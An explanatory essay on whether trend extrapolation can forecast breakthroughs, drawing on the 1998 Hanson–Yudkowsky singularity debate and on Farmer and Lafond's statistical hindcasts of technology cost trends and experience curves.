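# Can trend extrapolation forecast breakthroughs that depend on genius and deliberate effort?

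## The objection and the forecasts it is aimed at

Trend extrapolation forecasts a quantity by continuing the pattern of its past values. Forecasters use it for the price of solar panels, the number of transistors on a chip, the size of the world economy and the abilities of AI systems. Critics have long objected that it misses the events that matter most. They argue that breakthroughs (inventions or discoveries that small improvements to existing methods would not soon have reached) come from a few gifted people or from a decision to try hard, neither of which can be seen in a trend. Some critics add that minds smarter than human ones would change the rate of discovery, so trends from human history would no longer apply.

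An early and unusually direct exchange on the question took place in September 1998 on the Extropians mailing list, an internet forum for people interested in radical future technology. Robin Hanson, an economist then at Berkeley, had asked 34 people to comment on the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge's idea of the "singularity". *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) had used the word for the arrival of superhuman intelligence, a point at which "our old models must be discarded". Thirteen people sent comments and Vinge answered them. Two weeks of open discussion followed, as Hanson recounts in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Those who joined included Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was designing what he called a seed AI, a program meant to improve its own code.

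### Big insights and small ones

Hanson had argued that easy big improvements are very rare, that people use them up first, and that growth comes mainly from many small improvements spread across an economy. In a reply on 8 September, *Re: Human AI to superhuman*, Yudkowsky (1998) described the history of AI as a few big successes among many failures. He named five successes: the speech-understanding program HEARSAY II, David Marr's theory of vision, neural networks, the analogy-making program Copycat, and EURISKO, a program that revised its own rules of thumb. AI had hit bottlenecks between these successes, and he expected a self-improving AI to advance just as unevenly.

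Two days later, Hanson (1998) proposed a test in *Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*. If half a dozen insights accounted for most of the progress in AI, they would fit on one short page, and anyone who understood the page could program AI nearly as well as anyone else. In practice, AI programmers need years of reading and experience, so small insights must account for much of the progress. Hanson added that EURISKO's author, Douglas Lenat, had decided that researchers had already found most of the ideas that bring large gains, and had moved on to Cyc, a project to collect commonsense knowledge piece by piece.

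Yudkowsky's reply, *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman* (1998), more or less supplied the page, with a line on each of the five. He also summarized general relativity in two sentences, saying that gravity is a curvature of space-time and that an object in free fall follows a straight line through it. He wrote that those sentences take years to understand, yet express one big insight rather than many small ones. He argued that genius "counts for fully as much as experience" and gets more attention because it is rarer. Lenat, he said, had succeeded with one large idea and then failed with a great many small ones.

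The reply undermines Hanson's one-page test, because an idea can be short to state and still very hard to have or to use. But a reader needs years of physics to understand the two sentences, and those years supply the kind of smaller insights Hanson had in mind, so the test can't separate the two views. A better test would measure how much each idea improved what programs could do. Hanson came close to this later in the month, in a passage that Yudkowsky quotes in *Re: Punctuated Equilibrium Theory* (1998). He wrote that AI researchers had found the big concepts early, had found fewer as time went on, and had none left in view that would make AI programs ten times as productive on average. Yudkowsky accepted this as a description of the past and present but denied that the supply of big concepts had run out.

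Another participant, Peter McCluskey, doubted that the five were big wins. In *Re: Human AI to superhuman*, McCluskey (1998) pointed out that neural-network research began in the 1940s and had still achieved little that anyone could prove. He thought that with advances like these, the average person would take about a century to notice a singularity. He was wrong about the worth of neural networks, which today's leading AI systems use, but he had a point about the delay. The insight was decades old before it produced large-scale results, and those results required far more computing power. Both Hanson and Yudkowsky had allowed for such cases, which are a problem for anyone who treats breakthroughs and trends as alternatives, because computing power is a quantity that forecasters extrapolate.

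In *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, John Clark (1998) then asked what would happen if AI does need a billion small insights, as Hanson argued, but their rate of discovery "increases astronomically". Hanson (1998) replied the next day that he would first need an analysis of why the rate should rise so much. He agreed that an AI able to pass on acquired improvements directly would change faster, all else equal, but he saw the whole dispute as being about how much faster and whether all else is equal.

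Yudkowsky proposed positive feedback as the missing analysis, since a smarter program is better at making itself smarter. Hanson (1998), in *AI big wins*, objected that positive feedback in the ordinary sense had been around for a long time without causing a break with history. Yudkowsky's reply, *Re: AI big wins* (1998), gave a definition that can be used in calculations. With computing power held fixed, the AI improves itself, the improved version improves itself again, and so on, and the gains are added up. A small total counts as a bottleneck and a large one as a breakthrough. In a hypothetical case where each gain makes possible a further gain half its size, the total is twice the first gain. If each further gain is instead 99% the size of the one before, the total is a hundred times the first.

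Hanson's best argument bears on that ratio. He imagined an AI with a list of ideas for improving itself, each of which either fails or yields a 10% gain. As the AI improves, it can implement any given idea sooner, but it tries the most promising ideas first, so the remaining ones get worse. Yudkowsky welcomed the argument, but answered that the key steps would be human programmers' changes to the fundamental architecture. Hanson (1998), in a further *Re: AI big wins*, replied that programmers also have a list and try the most promising ideas first. His argument shows that worsening ideas work against acceleration, but not that they outweigh the gains from faster implementation, and neither man had an estimate of the ratio.

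### Levels and slopes

Hanson had a historical argument as well, and it needs some arithmetic. Suppose a quantity $y$ grows by a constant fraction $r$ each year from a starting value $y_0$. After $t$ years

$$y_t = y_0(1+r)^t, \qquad \log y_t = \log y_0 + t\,\log(1+r).$$

This curve gets steeper over time on an ordinary chart, but it is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal multiples (1 to 10 is as far as 10 to 100). The line is straight because each year adds the same amount, $\log(1+r)$, to its height, so its slope gives the growth rate. The simplest trend forecast is made by extending the line with a ruler and reading off its value at a later date.

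Such a forecast can fail because the trend changes level or because it changes slope. A change in level, or discontinuity, is a jump above the value the past trend predicted, measured in years of progress at the old rate. For example, if an invention doubled the output of an economy overnight, and the economy then went back to doubling every 58 years as before, output would stay 58 years ahead of the old trend permanently. A change in slope is a change in the growth rate, such as the doubling time falling from 58 years to 15. Hardly anyone could tell at first, but after 58 years the economy would be about fifteen times its starting size instead of twice, and the gap would still be widening.

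Hanson claimed that history shows sharp changes in slope but hardly any in level. For example, the Cro-Magnons, the early modern humans of Europe, did not multiply a hundredfold in a few years. His evidence was a long series of estimates of world economic product. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) fitted a sum of exponential curves to these estimates. The doubling times and dates below are his, and the annual rates follow from the doubling times.

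| Growth mode | Doubling time | Growth per year | Became dominant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 0.0003% | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 0.08% | 4700 BC |
| Unnamed transition | 58 years | 1.2% | 1730 |
| Industry | 15 years | 4.7% | 1903 |

On this reading, only a handful of the thousands of large changes in economic history were fundamental. The rest either mattered little or would have happened at about the same time anyway.

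Yudkowsky thought Hanson was looking at the wrong quantity. He argued that evolution made humans smarter, and smarter humans built up culture and population, but their intelligence did not feed back into evolution or into itself. The record of population or output therefore could not be used to predict what happens when intelligence does feed back. He represented this feedback as $y' = P(y)$, where the rate of progress depends on the level already reached. He meant the equation only to show the flaw in other people's analogies, and said he would bet everything he owned against a real AI following it.

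Extrapolators need not assume that the current slope will last forever. Three months before the exchange, Hanson (1998) had told the same list in *Long-Run Growth Trends* that the economy might switch within about fifty years to a doubling time between one month and four years. He treated past changes of slope as a sample for guessing the next one. The sample has three or four members, and the forecast depends heavily on the formula used. In the revised paper, a formula that lets growth modes blend more or less gradually fits the data about as well as the sum of exponentials (an average error of 1.7% against 1.8%) and gives a next doubling time of around two weeks. A hyperbola, which describes growth that keeps accelerating, fits the same data with an error of 10% and reaches infinity in 2004.

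Choosing among such curves is difficult. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* notes that people often fit a curve to population or output without specifying how the errors behave, and that every model fits when the errors are left unspecified. AI Impacts, in *Historical economic growth trends*, finds it unclear whether a forecaster should extend the very long record of accelerating growth or the recent period in which growth has stagnated.

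### Three claims in one objection

The objection to these forecasts combines three claims, about people, effort and minds, and any one of them could be true even if the other two are false.

**Breakthroughs need rare people.** Two kinds of evidence would support this claim: discoveries that only one person or group made, though existing knowledge had permitted them for decades, and fields that stalled when a few individuals left. Multiples, which are discoveries that two or more people make independently, would count against it, especially if they came within a few years of each other. General relativity, however deep the insight, supports the claim only if nobody else would have found the theory for a long time. A forecast can survive even if the claim is true. If gifted people turn up at a steady rate and each adds a little to a large total, the total still follows a smooth curve. The claim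 threatens a forecast when one person's contribution is large compared with an ordinary year's progress. This issue came up again in 2021, in a debate over whether big advances rest on secrets that few people know.

**Breakthroughs need a decision to try.** Evidence for this claim would be a trend that steepens soon after a government or company commits people and money, while comparable fields without the money continue at their old pace. A trend that holds steady through large swings in spending would count against it, as would a costly effort that achieved little because the underlying knowledge wasn't ready. However, effort often grows at a fairly constant rate. The past trend then already reflects that growth, and anyone who extends it is assuming, usually without saying so, that effort will keep growing.

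Hanson and Yudkowsky barely touched on effort. Damien Sullivan came closer to addressing it in a post that Hanson selected from the discussion (Hal Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). He described the Moon programme as a huge structure that formed when enough of the economy agreed to send something there, and dissolved once the project proved unsupportable. In 1965, extrapolating how far people had travelled from Earth would not have predicted the Moon landing. The same method in 1970 would not have predicted that nobody would go back for fifty years after 1972.

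**Vinge claims that a new kind of mind would make the past a poor guide.** This claim is the hardest to test beforehand because the record contains no such mind. The nearest evidence is what happened when thinking became faster or better by other means. In the same collection, Hanson offered two observations against a link between processor speed and progress. Growth accelerated enormously over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran no faster, and computers then became vastly faster over the twentieth century without much increase in growth. The second observation is the stronger objection, since the first shows only that growth can accelerate without faster thinking. Finney answered that computers might still supply too small a share of the world's thinking to matter, and that the effect would appear once they supplied most of it.

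If Finney is right, the evidence of 1998 doesn't count against the claim, but his answer also commits him to predicting that progress will speed up as machines do a larger share of the thinking. Hanson thought that even on Finney's assumptions the economy might double about every two years, and he wasn't sure that was fast enough for Vinge's scenario. It would still be a far larger change of slope than the one between Hanson's last two growth modes.

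### Which forecasts the objection hits

Not everyone who expects a singularity relies on extrapolating trends. In an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky (2007) sorted them into three schools and attributed to each a modest core claim and a much stronger one.

The accelerating-change school holds that technological change speeds up further change, so people who expect the next few decades to resemble the last few will expect too little. Its strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, and that forecasters can therefore date new technologies fairly precisely. LessWrong's entry on the singularity cites evidence such as Moore's law (in its general form, that a technology's cost or performance changes by a roughly constant percentage each year), internet speed, gene sequencing and the resolution of brain scans. Ray Kurzweil, the school's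 best-known advocate, derives dates from what he calls the law of accelerating returns. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account, reports them as 2029 for an AI that can do everything a human being can, and 2045 for a billionfold increase in intelligence through merging with machines.

The intelligence-explosion school, in which Yudkowsky placed himself and the statistician I. J. Good, does not depend on such a curve. Its core claim is that intelligence produces technology, so technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong version, each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, and the process runs away like a chain reaction, "not necessarily on a smooth exponential pathway". This goes further than Yudkowsky's 1998 definition, which presumed that the gains add up to a finite total. The strong form of Vinge's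 event-horizon school holds that nobody can predict what a mind smarter than their own will do, so the future after such minds appear is wholly unpredictable.

Yudkowsky observed that the schools' core claims support one another but their strong claims conflict. Anyone who extends today's Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict what computers will be like in 2099 contradicts Vinge's school by making any prediction about that period. They also contradict the intelligence-explosion school by assuming that machines will do research at the pace humans did.

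The objection from genius and effort is therefore aimed at forecasts like Kurzweil's. If it succeeds, his dates lose their support, but the case for an intelligence explosion is largely unaffected, because it rests on a feedback loop rather than on the smoothness of any past curve. Similarly, even if a forecaster were right about every chip until machines took over chip design, that record would be little evidence of what would happen afterward.

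The objection does not give the intelligence-explosion school a reason to ignore history. Hanson and Yudkowsky resumed their argument in late 2008, still divided over how sudden and how local the change would be. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) proposed that each side write down its assumptions about how much further improvement a given improvement leads to, and state which assumptions the historical record rules out. More recently, Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* treats software, chip technology and chip production as separate feedback loops with different time lags. Any of these loops might turn out too weak to produce runaway progress without the others.

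## How a trend forecast is made and how far off it tends to be

When Hanson and Yudkowsky argued over extending growth curves, neither had a record of how well such forecasts had done. That record now exists for technology costs. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) set out a simple rule for extending a cost trend, calculated how large its errors should be, and compared those predicted errors with the actual errors in thousands of forecasts for past years.

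### From a list of costs to a forecast

Suppose a forecaster knows what one unit of a technology cost, after inflation, in each of the last eleven years. The first step is to take the natural logarithm of each cost, written $y$, which turns a constant percentage fall into a constant subtraction. The second is to average the ten yearly changes in $y$. This average is the drift, $\hat\mu$. With $m$ yearly changes,

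$$\hat\mu = \frac{y_t - y_{t-m}}{m},$$

so only the first and last years affect it. The years in between matter for the third step, which is to estimate the scatter $K$, the standard deviation of the yearly changes around their average. A cost that falls by the same percentage every year has a $K$ of zero. A cost that plunges in some years and rises in others can have the same drift and a large $K$.

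The forecast then starts from the latest cost and applies the drift once for each of the $\tau$ years ahead:

$$\hat y_{t+\tau} = y_t + \hat\mu\,\tau.$$

This gives a median, so the actual cost should be as likely to end up above it as below.

A more natural way to extrapolate by hand is to draw the best-fitting line through all the points. A forecast from this line has the cost return to it after an unusually expensive year. Farmer and Lafond instead use a random walk with drift, $y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$, in which each year's surprise $n_t$ shifts every later cost as well. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) had used fitted lines, so its forecast for solar electricity dropped sharply in the first year, because recent prices had risen above the line. Farmer and Lafond found the random walk more accurate on average, especially over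 short horizons.

### How the error grows

The forecast can miss because new surprises arrive, and because the forecaster estimated the drift from a limited number of years. If the surprises are independent and normally distributed, the variance of the error in $y$ is

$$K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right).$$

The first term comes from new surprises. Each year adds a variance of $K^2$, which makes $K^2\tau$ after $\tau$ years, and more past data would not reduce it. The second term comes from error in estimating the drift. An average of $m$ yearly changes has a standard error of $K/\sqrt{m}$. The same error enters the forecast every year, so after $\tau$ years it has grown to $\tau K/\sqrt{m}$, and squaring that gives $K^2\tau^2/m$. The second term becomes larger than the first when the forecast covers more years than the past data ($\tau > m$).

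Solar panels have a drift of about −0.10 a year and a $K$ of about 0.15. With ten yearly changes on record ($m = 10$) and a forecast ten years ahead ($\tau = 10$), the logarithm of the cost should fall by 1, so the median forecast is $e^{-1}$, or about 37% of today's cost. The variance is $0.15^2 \times (10 + 10) = 0.45$ and the standard deviation is 0.67, so one standard deviation multiplies or divides the cost by $e^{0.67}$, or about 2.0. That gives a band from 19% to 72% of today's cost, and about a 7% chance that the technology will cost more in ten years than it does now. With 33 yearly changes instead of ten, the factor would shrink from 2.0 to 1.7, and even an endless record would only bring it down to 1.6.

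These figures assume $K$ is known. In practice $K$ is also an estimate, which raises the expected squared error by a factor of $(m-1)/(m-3)$, an increase of 29% when $m$ is ten and 100% when $m$ is five.

Real surprises are also not independent. A year of unusually fast progress tends to come before another one, so Farmer and Lafond let a share $\theta$ of each surprise carry over into the following year. They kept the forecasting rule as it was, but the expected error grows because successive surprises cancel out less often. If $A$ stands for $\tau + \tau^2/m$, the bracket in the simpler formula, the variance becomes

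$$\frac{K^2}{1+\theta^2}\left[(1+\theta)^2 A - 2\theta\left(1 + \frac{A}{m}\right)\right].$$

With their preferred $\theta$ of 0.63, the standard deviation in the example rises from 0.67 to 0.89. The band widens to a factor of 2.4 either way, and the chance of a cost increase rises to about 13%.

### The hindcasts

A hindcast tests a method by having it forecast a past period using only data from before that period. For their hindcasts, Farmer and Lafond started with 66 cost series and kept the 53 that showed statistically significant improvement. They gave the rule six years of data (an $m$ of five), forecast every later year up to 20 years ahead, then moved the starting point forward a year and repeated the process, producing 6,391 forecasts in all.

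The series differ enormously in speed. In the table below, the last column shows where ten years of each drift would take the cost.

| Technology | Drift per year | Scatter $K$ | Cost after ten years, as a share of the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | −0.84 | 0.83 | 0.02% |
| Transistors | −0.50 | 0.24 | 0.7% |
| Solar panels | −0.10 | 0.15 | 37% |
| Wind turbines (Denmark) | −0.04 | 0.05 | 67% |
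| Primary aluminium | −0.02 | 0.08 | 82% |
| Nuclear electricity (not in the tests) | +0.13 | 0.22 | 367% |

Technologies that improve faster generally have more scatter too, so the most impressive trends are also the ones with the widest error bands.

Farmer and Lafond divided each error by the technology's own estimated $K$ so that they could pool the errors. The squared errors grew with the horizon much as expected, but they were about twice as large as the formula predicts when surprises are independent. Setting $\theta$ to 0.63 removes the discrepancy. They chose that value to match the errors, so the match in average size is little evidence for the model. The better evidence is that this single value fits nearly the whole range of horizons and gives roughly the right share of large and small errors. When they estimated $\theta$ directly from the individual series, the average was only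 about 0.25, too low to account for the errors. The higher value may be compensating for other flaws in the model, and they accept that using one $\theta$ for every technology is probably a simplification.

Two of the results bear on the critics' case. First, the errors kept shrinking as Farmer and Lafond used longer records, up to the 16 yearly changes they tested in detail. If drifts changed every few years, the older data would have made the forecasts worse. Second, at horizons beyond about 11 years, actual progress was slightly slower than forecast. If the method regularly missed breakthroughs, progress should have been faster than forecast.

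The record is much better evidence about forecasts five or ten years ahead than about forecasts 20 years ahead. Judging by the series lengths that Farmer and Lafond list, only nine of the 53 technologies have enough data for even one 20-year forecast. Just 121 of the 6,391 forecasts reach 20 years, and 54 of those come from a single series, US milk, which also supplies about a fifth of all the forecasts. The overall pattern did hold when Farmer and Lafond gave each technology equal weight or randomly dropped half of them.

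One of their real forecasts can now be checked. Solar panels cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, and a drift of −0.10 implies about $0.30 in 2023. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) puts the 2023 figure at $0.26 in 2020 dollars, slightly below the forecast after adjusting for inflation. The forecast band spans a factor of two on either side, which makes it easy to hit, so this one success adds only a little evidence to the hindcasts.

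### Moore's law and Wright's law

The rule described so far is a version of Moore's law in its general form, in which time is the only thing that predicts cost. Wright's law, from Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aircraft manufacture, uses experience instead. It holds that cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. If $x$ is the logarithm of cumulative production, then

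$$y = y_0 + \omega x,$$

and each doubling multiplies the cost by $2^{\omega}$. For solar panels, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, estimated $\omega$ at −0.38, which is a 23% fall per doubling.

Progress seems to depend on time under Moore's law and on cumulative production under Wright's law. Nagy and colleagues hindcast both laws and four other formulas on 62 technologies. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. A law based only on annual production, in which progress comes from economies of scale, did worse at short horizons. A formula that combined time and cumulative production fitted past data well but forecast so erratically that the researchers left it out of the final comparison. The differences between technologies were about ten times as large as the differences between laws, so forecast accuracy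 depends far more on the technology than on which of these formulas is used.

Lafond and colleagues repeated the comparison on 51 technologies with the random-walk approach. Wright's law requires future production figures, so they supplied the actual ones, which gave it a large advantage. It was still only slightly more accurate, and when one law made a large error, the other usually made a similar one.

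Wright's law and Moore's law give similar forecasts because production tends to grow exponentially. If the logarithm of cumulative production rises by a steady $r$ each year, Wright's law implies a steady yearly drift of $\omega r$, which is Moore's law. For solar panels, $r$ was 0.318, so $\omega r$ is −0.121, the same as the drift that Lafond and colleagues measured directly. Swings in yearly output don't affect this match much, because one bad year barely changes cumulative production.

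The two laws give different forecasts once production stops growing at its old rate. Baumgärtner and Farmer point out that this has to happen for solar and wind power, which would supply all useful energy by about 2036 if deployment kept growing as it has. Their median forecast for solar electricity in 2050 is about $8 per megawatt-hour under Moore's law, and $12 to $15 under Wright's law with plausible scenarios for slower deployment. They consider it an open question which method to use.

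The laws would also give different forecasts if a government deliberately raised production. Wright's law would then predict that costs fall faster, assuming that higher production lowers costs. Lafond and colleagues stress that nobody has established this, and cheaper products also sell more, so falling costs could partly explain the rise in production.

To forecast a date with Wright's law, a forecaster must also forecast production. *From Sputnik to Starship*, a study of launch costs, finds that they follow Wright's law almost perfectly and projects a fall from roughly $3,800 per kilogram to $300 by 2040. This projection assumes that the mass sent into orbit keeps growing by 13.3% a year, the average since 2010. The study starts the average there because a statistical test suggests that costs began falling faster with experience around then. The forecaster must also decide whose experience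 to count. *The structure of technological learning* examines electrolysers, which use electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. Its projections differ materially depending on how experience spills over between regions and designs, even when the assumed learning rate is the same.

Neither law reliably forecasts a total cost whose parts fall at different rates. Wind turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year, but Baumgärtner and Farmer find that the rest of the investment in a wind farm, such as installation and permits, has not become cheaper. As turbines become a smaller share of the total cost, the total falls more slowly. They expect wind power to approach a floor of about $35 per megawatt-hour, while both parts of the cost of solar keep falling. Extending the past trend in wind's total cost would miss this slowdown, even though each part had kept to its own trend.

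### Experts against models

The usual alternative to a formula is to ask experts on the technology. They can consider a promising laboratory result or an upcoming subsidy, which a record of past costs can't include. If experts can foresee breakthroughs, their forecasts should be more accurate than extrapolated ones.

In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared two kinds of cost forecast for six energy technologies with the costs observed in 2019. One kind came from surveys of experts, and the other from models based on versions of Moore's and Wright's laws, run from past starting dates. The models' ranges, from the 5th to the 95th percentile, contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. The models' medians were also closer for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent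 technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account of the work by CMCC, a climate research centre that took part.

Much of the experts' error came from overconfidence. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts*, likewise report that in earlier reviews actual values too often fell outside the ranges experts had given. Experts have erred in both directions. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades forecasts of US nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three. Experts were too pessimistic about wind power. Beiter, Wiser and colleagues, in *Expert Elicitation Survey Predicts 37% to 49% Declines in Wind Energy Costs*, found that experts surveyed in 2020 expected costs in 2050 to be half of what an equivalent survey had predicted five years earlier.

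Fear of ridicule may make experts' forecasts pessimistic, but it doesn't affect a formula's output. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that experts risk ridicule if they predict an 80% fall in cost over ten years, although the cost of solar power has already fallen that fast.

But the comparison covers at most ten years and six technologies from a single sector, whose costs tend to move together, and Meng and colleagues warn against concluding that models are generally better. The models weren't especially accurate in absolute terms either, since both methods overestimated costs in five of the six cases. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was a change across the whole energy sector, driven by policy and by social and market forces. That supports part of the critics' case, since a decision to try harder may have pushed progress above its trend. But the experts underestimated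 this progress by more than the models did, even though they could see the policies coming.

### The technologies that left no record

A hindcast can only use technologies that somebody measured for years. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten unbroken years of both cost and production data for a product whose basic unit had stayed the same, so anything that failed in the laboratory or sold for only three years is missing. Lafond and colleagues say their data probably have a strong sample bias, because the series come from published studies of experience curves, and people tend to publish these studies about products that have an experience curve. They also kept only technologies whose production was growing.

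Farmer and Lafond filtered out technologies that failed a test for improvement over the full series, including the years that the hindcasts went on to forecast. A forecaster in 1975 couldn't have known which technologies would pass. The 13 that failed included nuclear electricity, crude oil, petrol and sugar. If costs for any of these fell for a few years and then rose, the filter removed a forecasting failure from the results. The hindcasts therefore show how well the method does for technologies that turned out to improve. For a young technology that may yet stall, the true chance of a reversal is probably higher than the formula gives.

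Trend extrapolation can't be used on a technology that has barely begun, because there is no trend yet, and asking experts to estimate the cost works badly. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes an alternative developed by Sievert and colleagues (2024). They asked experts to rate how complex a design is and how much it needs customizing for each site, which experts can judge fairly reliably, and matched those ratings to the learning rates of similar existing technologies. This is still extrapolation, but it uses the trends of similar technologies. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the resulting cost ranges overlapped with 83–100% of the actual costs.

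All of these methods forecast a measured quantity, such as price, for a kind of product that people already make or have designed. The 2013 solar forecast predicted the price per watt for 2023, but not which cell design would achieve it. Forecasts of named inventions have a worse record. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* finds that the breakthrough technologies picked by MIT's *Technology Review* have mostly been poor forecasts.

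### Where past breakthroughs enter the forecast

The past costs used in this rule already include the effects of earlier breakthroughs, so using it does not require assuming that nothing surprising will happen. Suppose that over ten years the logarithm of a cost fell by 0.05 in each of nine years and by 0.55 in the other, when a new process cut the cost by 42%. The drift is −0.10 and $K$ is 0.16, almost the same as in the solar example. Without the breakthrough, the drift would have been −0.05 and $K$ would have been zero.

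The median forecast is again that the cost in ten years will be 37% of today's, which is what one more breakthrough of the same size would produce. With no breakthrough the cost would be 61% of today's, and with two it would be 22%. Both outcomes fall within one standard deviation of the forecast. The forecaster has therefore allowed for breakthroughs without knowing what they will be, when they will come or who will make them.

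The expected errors also reflect breakthroughs in other technologies, through $\theta$. Farmer and Lafond's data contain several clear breaks in trend, which they left in. They then chose $\theta$ so that the expected errors matched the actual ones, breaks included. They conclude that such breaks are neither large enough nor common enough to make forecasting useless. They also found little evidence that the yearly surprises are heavy-tailed, meaning dominated by a few enormous ones. An earlier paper, *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010), argues that any formula for a technology's cost will probably fail when the technology changes substantially. The hindcasts suggest that this is too pessimistic as a general rule, at least for technologies that stayed in production long enough to leave a data series.

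The allowance only covers surprises of about the size and frequency seen before. If the next breakthrough in the example cut the cost by 90% instead of 42%, the cost after ten years would be about 6% of today's. Under the simple formula, the odds of that outcome are less than 1 in 100. Also, if a technology has a breakthrough about once every thirty years, most ten-year records will contain none, and the forecaster will estimate a slow drift with hardly any scatter. Data from other technologies can't fully correct this, because the formula multiplies the technology's own $K$, and a $K$ close to zero gives a narrow band whatever the value of $\theta$.

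## Why irregular inventions can add up to a smooth curve

Inventions arrive at irregular times and differ greatly in size, yet many of the costs in Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts fell at a fairly steady rate. Irregularities can average out across many small improvements, random search can produce regular progress, and new methods can take over as old ones reach their limits. These mechanisms depend on different conditions, so a forecaster who knows which one is producing a trend can tell what might end it.

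### Averaging over many improvements

Suppose engineers make $n$ improvements to a product in a year, and each lowers the logarithm of its cost by an amount with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$. If the improvements are independent, the year's total has a mean of $nm$ and a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{n}$. As a share of the mean, the variation from year to year is

$$\frac{s}{m\sqrt{n}}.$$

When $s$ equals $m$, this is 32% with ten improvements a year and 3% with 1,000. With that many improvements, a forecaster can predict the total without foreseeing any single one. If Hanson was right that growth comes mainly from many small improvements, this would explain why growth trends are smooth.

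But improvements are often not independent. Many may depend on the same new instrument, or stop when one large funder withdraws. If every pair has a correlation of just 0.1, the variation in this example never falls below 32%, however many improvements there are.

Averaging also works badly when sizes are heavy-tailed. Under a Pareto law, a common model of such sizes, the share of improvements larger than $x$ times the minimum size is $x^{-a}$. A lower exponent $a$ means more very large improvements. For $a$ above 1, the expected size of the largest of $n$ improvements, divided by their expected total, is approximately

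$$\frac{a-1}{a}\;\Gamma\!\left(1-\frac{1}{a}\right)n^{\frac{1}{a}-1},$$

where the gamma function $\Gamma$ contributes a factor of 1.35 at an exponent of 3 and 5.57 at an exponent of 1.2. The table applies this to 1,000 improvements a year. All figures are shares of the expected yearly total.

| Exponent | Largest improvement, expected size | Size exceeded in half of all years | Size exceeded one year in ten | Size exceeded one year in a hundred |
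|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.9% | 0.8% | 1.4% | 3% |
| 2 | 2.8% | 1.9% | 4.9% | 16% |
| 1.2 | 29% | 7% | 34% | 244% |

When the exponent is 3, no single idea changes the year's figure much. At 1.2, one person's idea can change it noticeably, and about once a century a single improvement is worth more than two average years of progress. More research barely smooths this out, because it would take a billion improvements a year to cut the largest one's expected share of the year's progress from 29% to 3%.

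The available evidence suggests many technologies are closer to the top of the table. Farmer and Lafond found little sign of heavy tails in yearly cost changes. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) quotes Katja Grace's 2013 survey of algorithmic progress in chess, Go, physics simulation and two kinds of mathematical problem. She found that improvements tended to be incremental and formed a fairly smooth curve on a scale of years. She cautioned that her estimates were probably optimistic, partly because fields with good measures of progress tend to progress faster.

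### Random search on a design

Averaging explains why progress is steady but not why costs should follow Wright's law. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) describes the economist John Muth's 1986 explanation for the law, in which workers on the shop floor search at random for better techniques.

In the simplest version, each trial produces a technique whose cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the workers adopt it only if it is cheaper than the current one. If the current cost is $c$, a trial succeeds with probability $c$, and a success halves the cost on average. The expected change per trial is therefore

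$$\frac{dc}{dt}\approx -\frac{c}{2}\times c = -\frac{c^2}{2}.$$

This gives an average cost of $1/(1+t)$ after $t$ trials, which is roughly proportional to $1/t$ when $t$ is large. Each success roughly halves the cost, but it also halves the chance that the next trial will succeed, so the next success takes about twice as many trials. Every doubling of trials therefore roughly halves the average cost. If trials keep pace with cumulative production, this is Wright's law.

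A single search is still very uneven, with only about seven successes on average in a thousand trials and about fourteen in a million. The curve is smooth because it averages many such searches, so a technology with only one part would improve in steps.

Real products have many parts, and changing one affects others. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, extended the search to such designs. In their model, each trial picks a part at random and draws new costs for that part and for all the parts that depend on it. The design keeps the changes only if the combined cost of the group falls. If every group contains $d$ parts, the total cost eventually follows

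$$c \propto t^{-1/(\gamma d)},$$

where $\gamma$ measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of a single part. In Muth's example, both $\gamma$ and $d$ equal 1.

Progress is slower when $d$ is larger because more new costs have to be low at once. If $\gamma$ is 1 and the cost of a group has fallen to a tenth of what it was, successful trials are ten times rarer for a group of one part and a thousand times rarer for a group of three. When $\gamma d$ equals 3, each doubling of trials cuts the cost by about 21%, close to what many industries record. The 23% for solar panels would imply a $\gamma d$ of about 2.6. The total number of parts does not affect the eventual rate.

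The same search process can produce steady or erratic progress, depending on the product's design. McNerney and colleagues simulated designs with seven parts. In one, four parts tied as the slowest to improve. These four came to make up most of the total cost, and their separate jumps averaged out. In another, one part was much harder to improve than the rest, so the total cost stayed flat for long periods and dropped sharply whenever a trial finally improved that part. In designs like this, the cost at any given time depends more on luck than on the trend.

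The model's inventors know nothing about the technology, yet costs fall regularly. A smooth cost curve is therefore not evidence for or against the involvement of brilliant engineers. McNerney and colleagues accept that an intelligent designer should do better than random trials, and $\gamma$ partly reflects how effective inventors are. A gifted designer could also rearrange a product so that its parts interact less. The model keeps these connections fixed, but if a redesign reduced $\gamma d$ from 3 to 2, each doubling of trials would cut the cost by 29% instead of 21%. Forecasters could not have predicted this change in slope from past costs.

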